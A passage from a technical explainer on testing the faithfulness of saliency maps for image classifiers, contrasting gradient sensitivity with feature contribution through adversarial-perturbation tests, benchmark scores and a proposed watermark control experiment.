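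Sensitivity can also reveal important pixels that contribution misses. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues use the example of a handwritten 7 that would look like a 9 if a few black pixels at the upper left turned white. Compared with a black baseline, those pixels contribute nothing, but the network depends on their staying black. An attack can find them, but a deletion test that fills pixels with black misses them because it leaves them unchanged.

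Their own test measures the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction when the attacker may alter only the pixels a map ranks highest. A good map should make this perturbation small. They also run the reverse test, in which the attacker may alter only the remaining pixels. In a linear model with weights $w$ and a lead of $m$ for the predicted class, the smallest perturbation within a set of pixels $S$ has length

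$$\frac{m}{\|w_S\|_2}.$$

Choosing the pixels with the largest weights makes this as small as possible, so the gradient map is again the best answer.

The results for a ResNet on ImageNet fit this account. Averaged over sets of different sizes, plain gradients scored 45.5, where lower is better. Random maps scored 56.1, better than both SHAP (60.0) and a method that blanks one feature at a time (58.5). Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues suggest that plain gradients did well because they don't assume a reference value such as black. That may be true, but a test that favors steep slopes would produce the same result. When the researchers switched to insertion with random fill values, where higher is better, plain gradients scored 86, behind Integrated Gradients at 110 and Expected Gradients at 151.

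Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests like these give conflicting results because they check different claims about the model. On this view, "the score would change most if this pixel changed slightly" and "the score is high because of this pixel" can both be accurate, and the right test depends on which claim the map is supposed to support. Finding where a network is easiest to attack requires the first kind of claim, while explaining why it made a decision usually requires the second.

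Shanklin and colleagues' formal framework also requires that a test's altered inputs be chosen without additional use of the model's score. Adversarial tests do use the score, since they compute the perturbation from the model's gradient. The test and a gradient map therefore share information before they are compared, though this doesn't make the test invalid.

### A control with a known cause

Nieradzik and colleagues considered attacks that don't use gradients but rejected them, arguing that such attacks could move an image further from natural ones even if each value changes by only 1. A gradient-free attack would remove some of the shared information, but the test still wouldn't measure contribution, because the effect of any tiny change depends on the slope.

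Hsieh, Fang and Wei defend AIM mainly with a random map, which shows that AIM does not give high scores to a map that contains no information. But a gradient map and a map of contributions both contain information, and the random control can't show which kind AIM scores highly. They recommend further tests on synthetic data where the relevant features are known.

Zhou and colleagues' watermark experiment provides most of what such a test needs, because the network must be using the watermark and the experimenter has a copy of each photograph without it. Removing the watermark therefore produces an image like those the network saw in training, which blacking out a region would not.

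It would be useful to add a map that marks exactly the watermark. The watermark should be strong enough that the network's score has levelled off, as it has for $x_1$ in the two-pixel example. The experimenter would then run the perturbation test and AIM on this perfect map and on the plain gradient map. If the gradient map scores higher, the test is measuring sensitivity. If the perfect map scores higher even though the slopes inside the watermark are close to zero, the test is also detecting contribution. An adversarial patch in a known position, as used for Impact Coverage, would allow a similar check on an ordinary network without retraining it.
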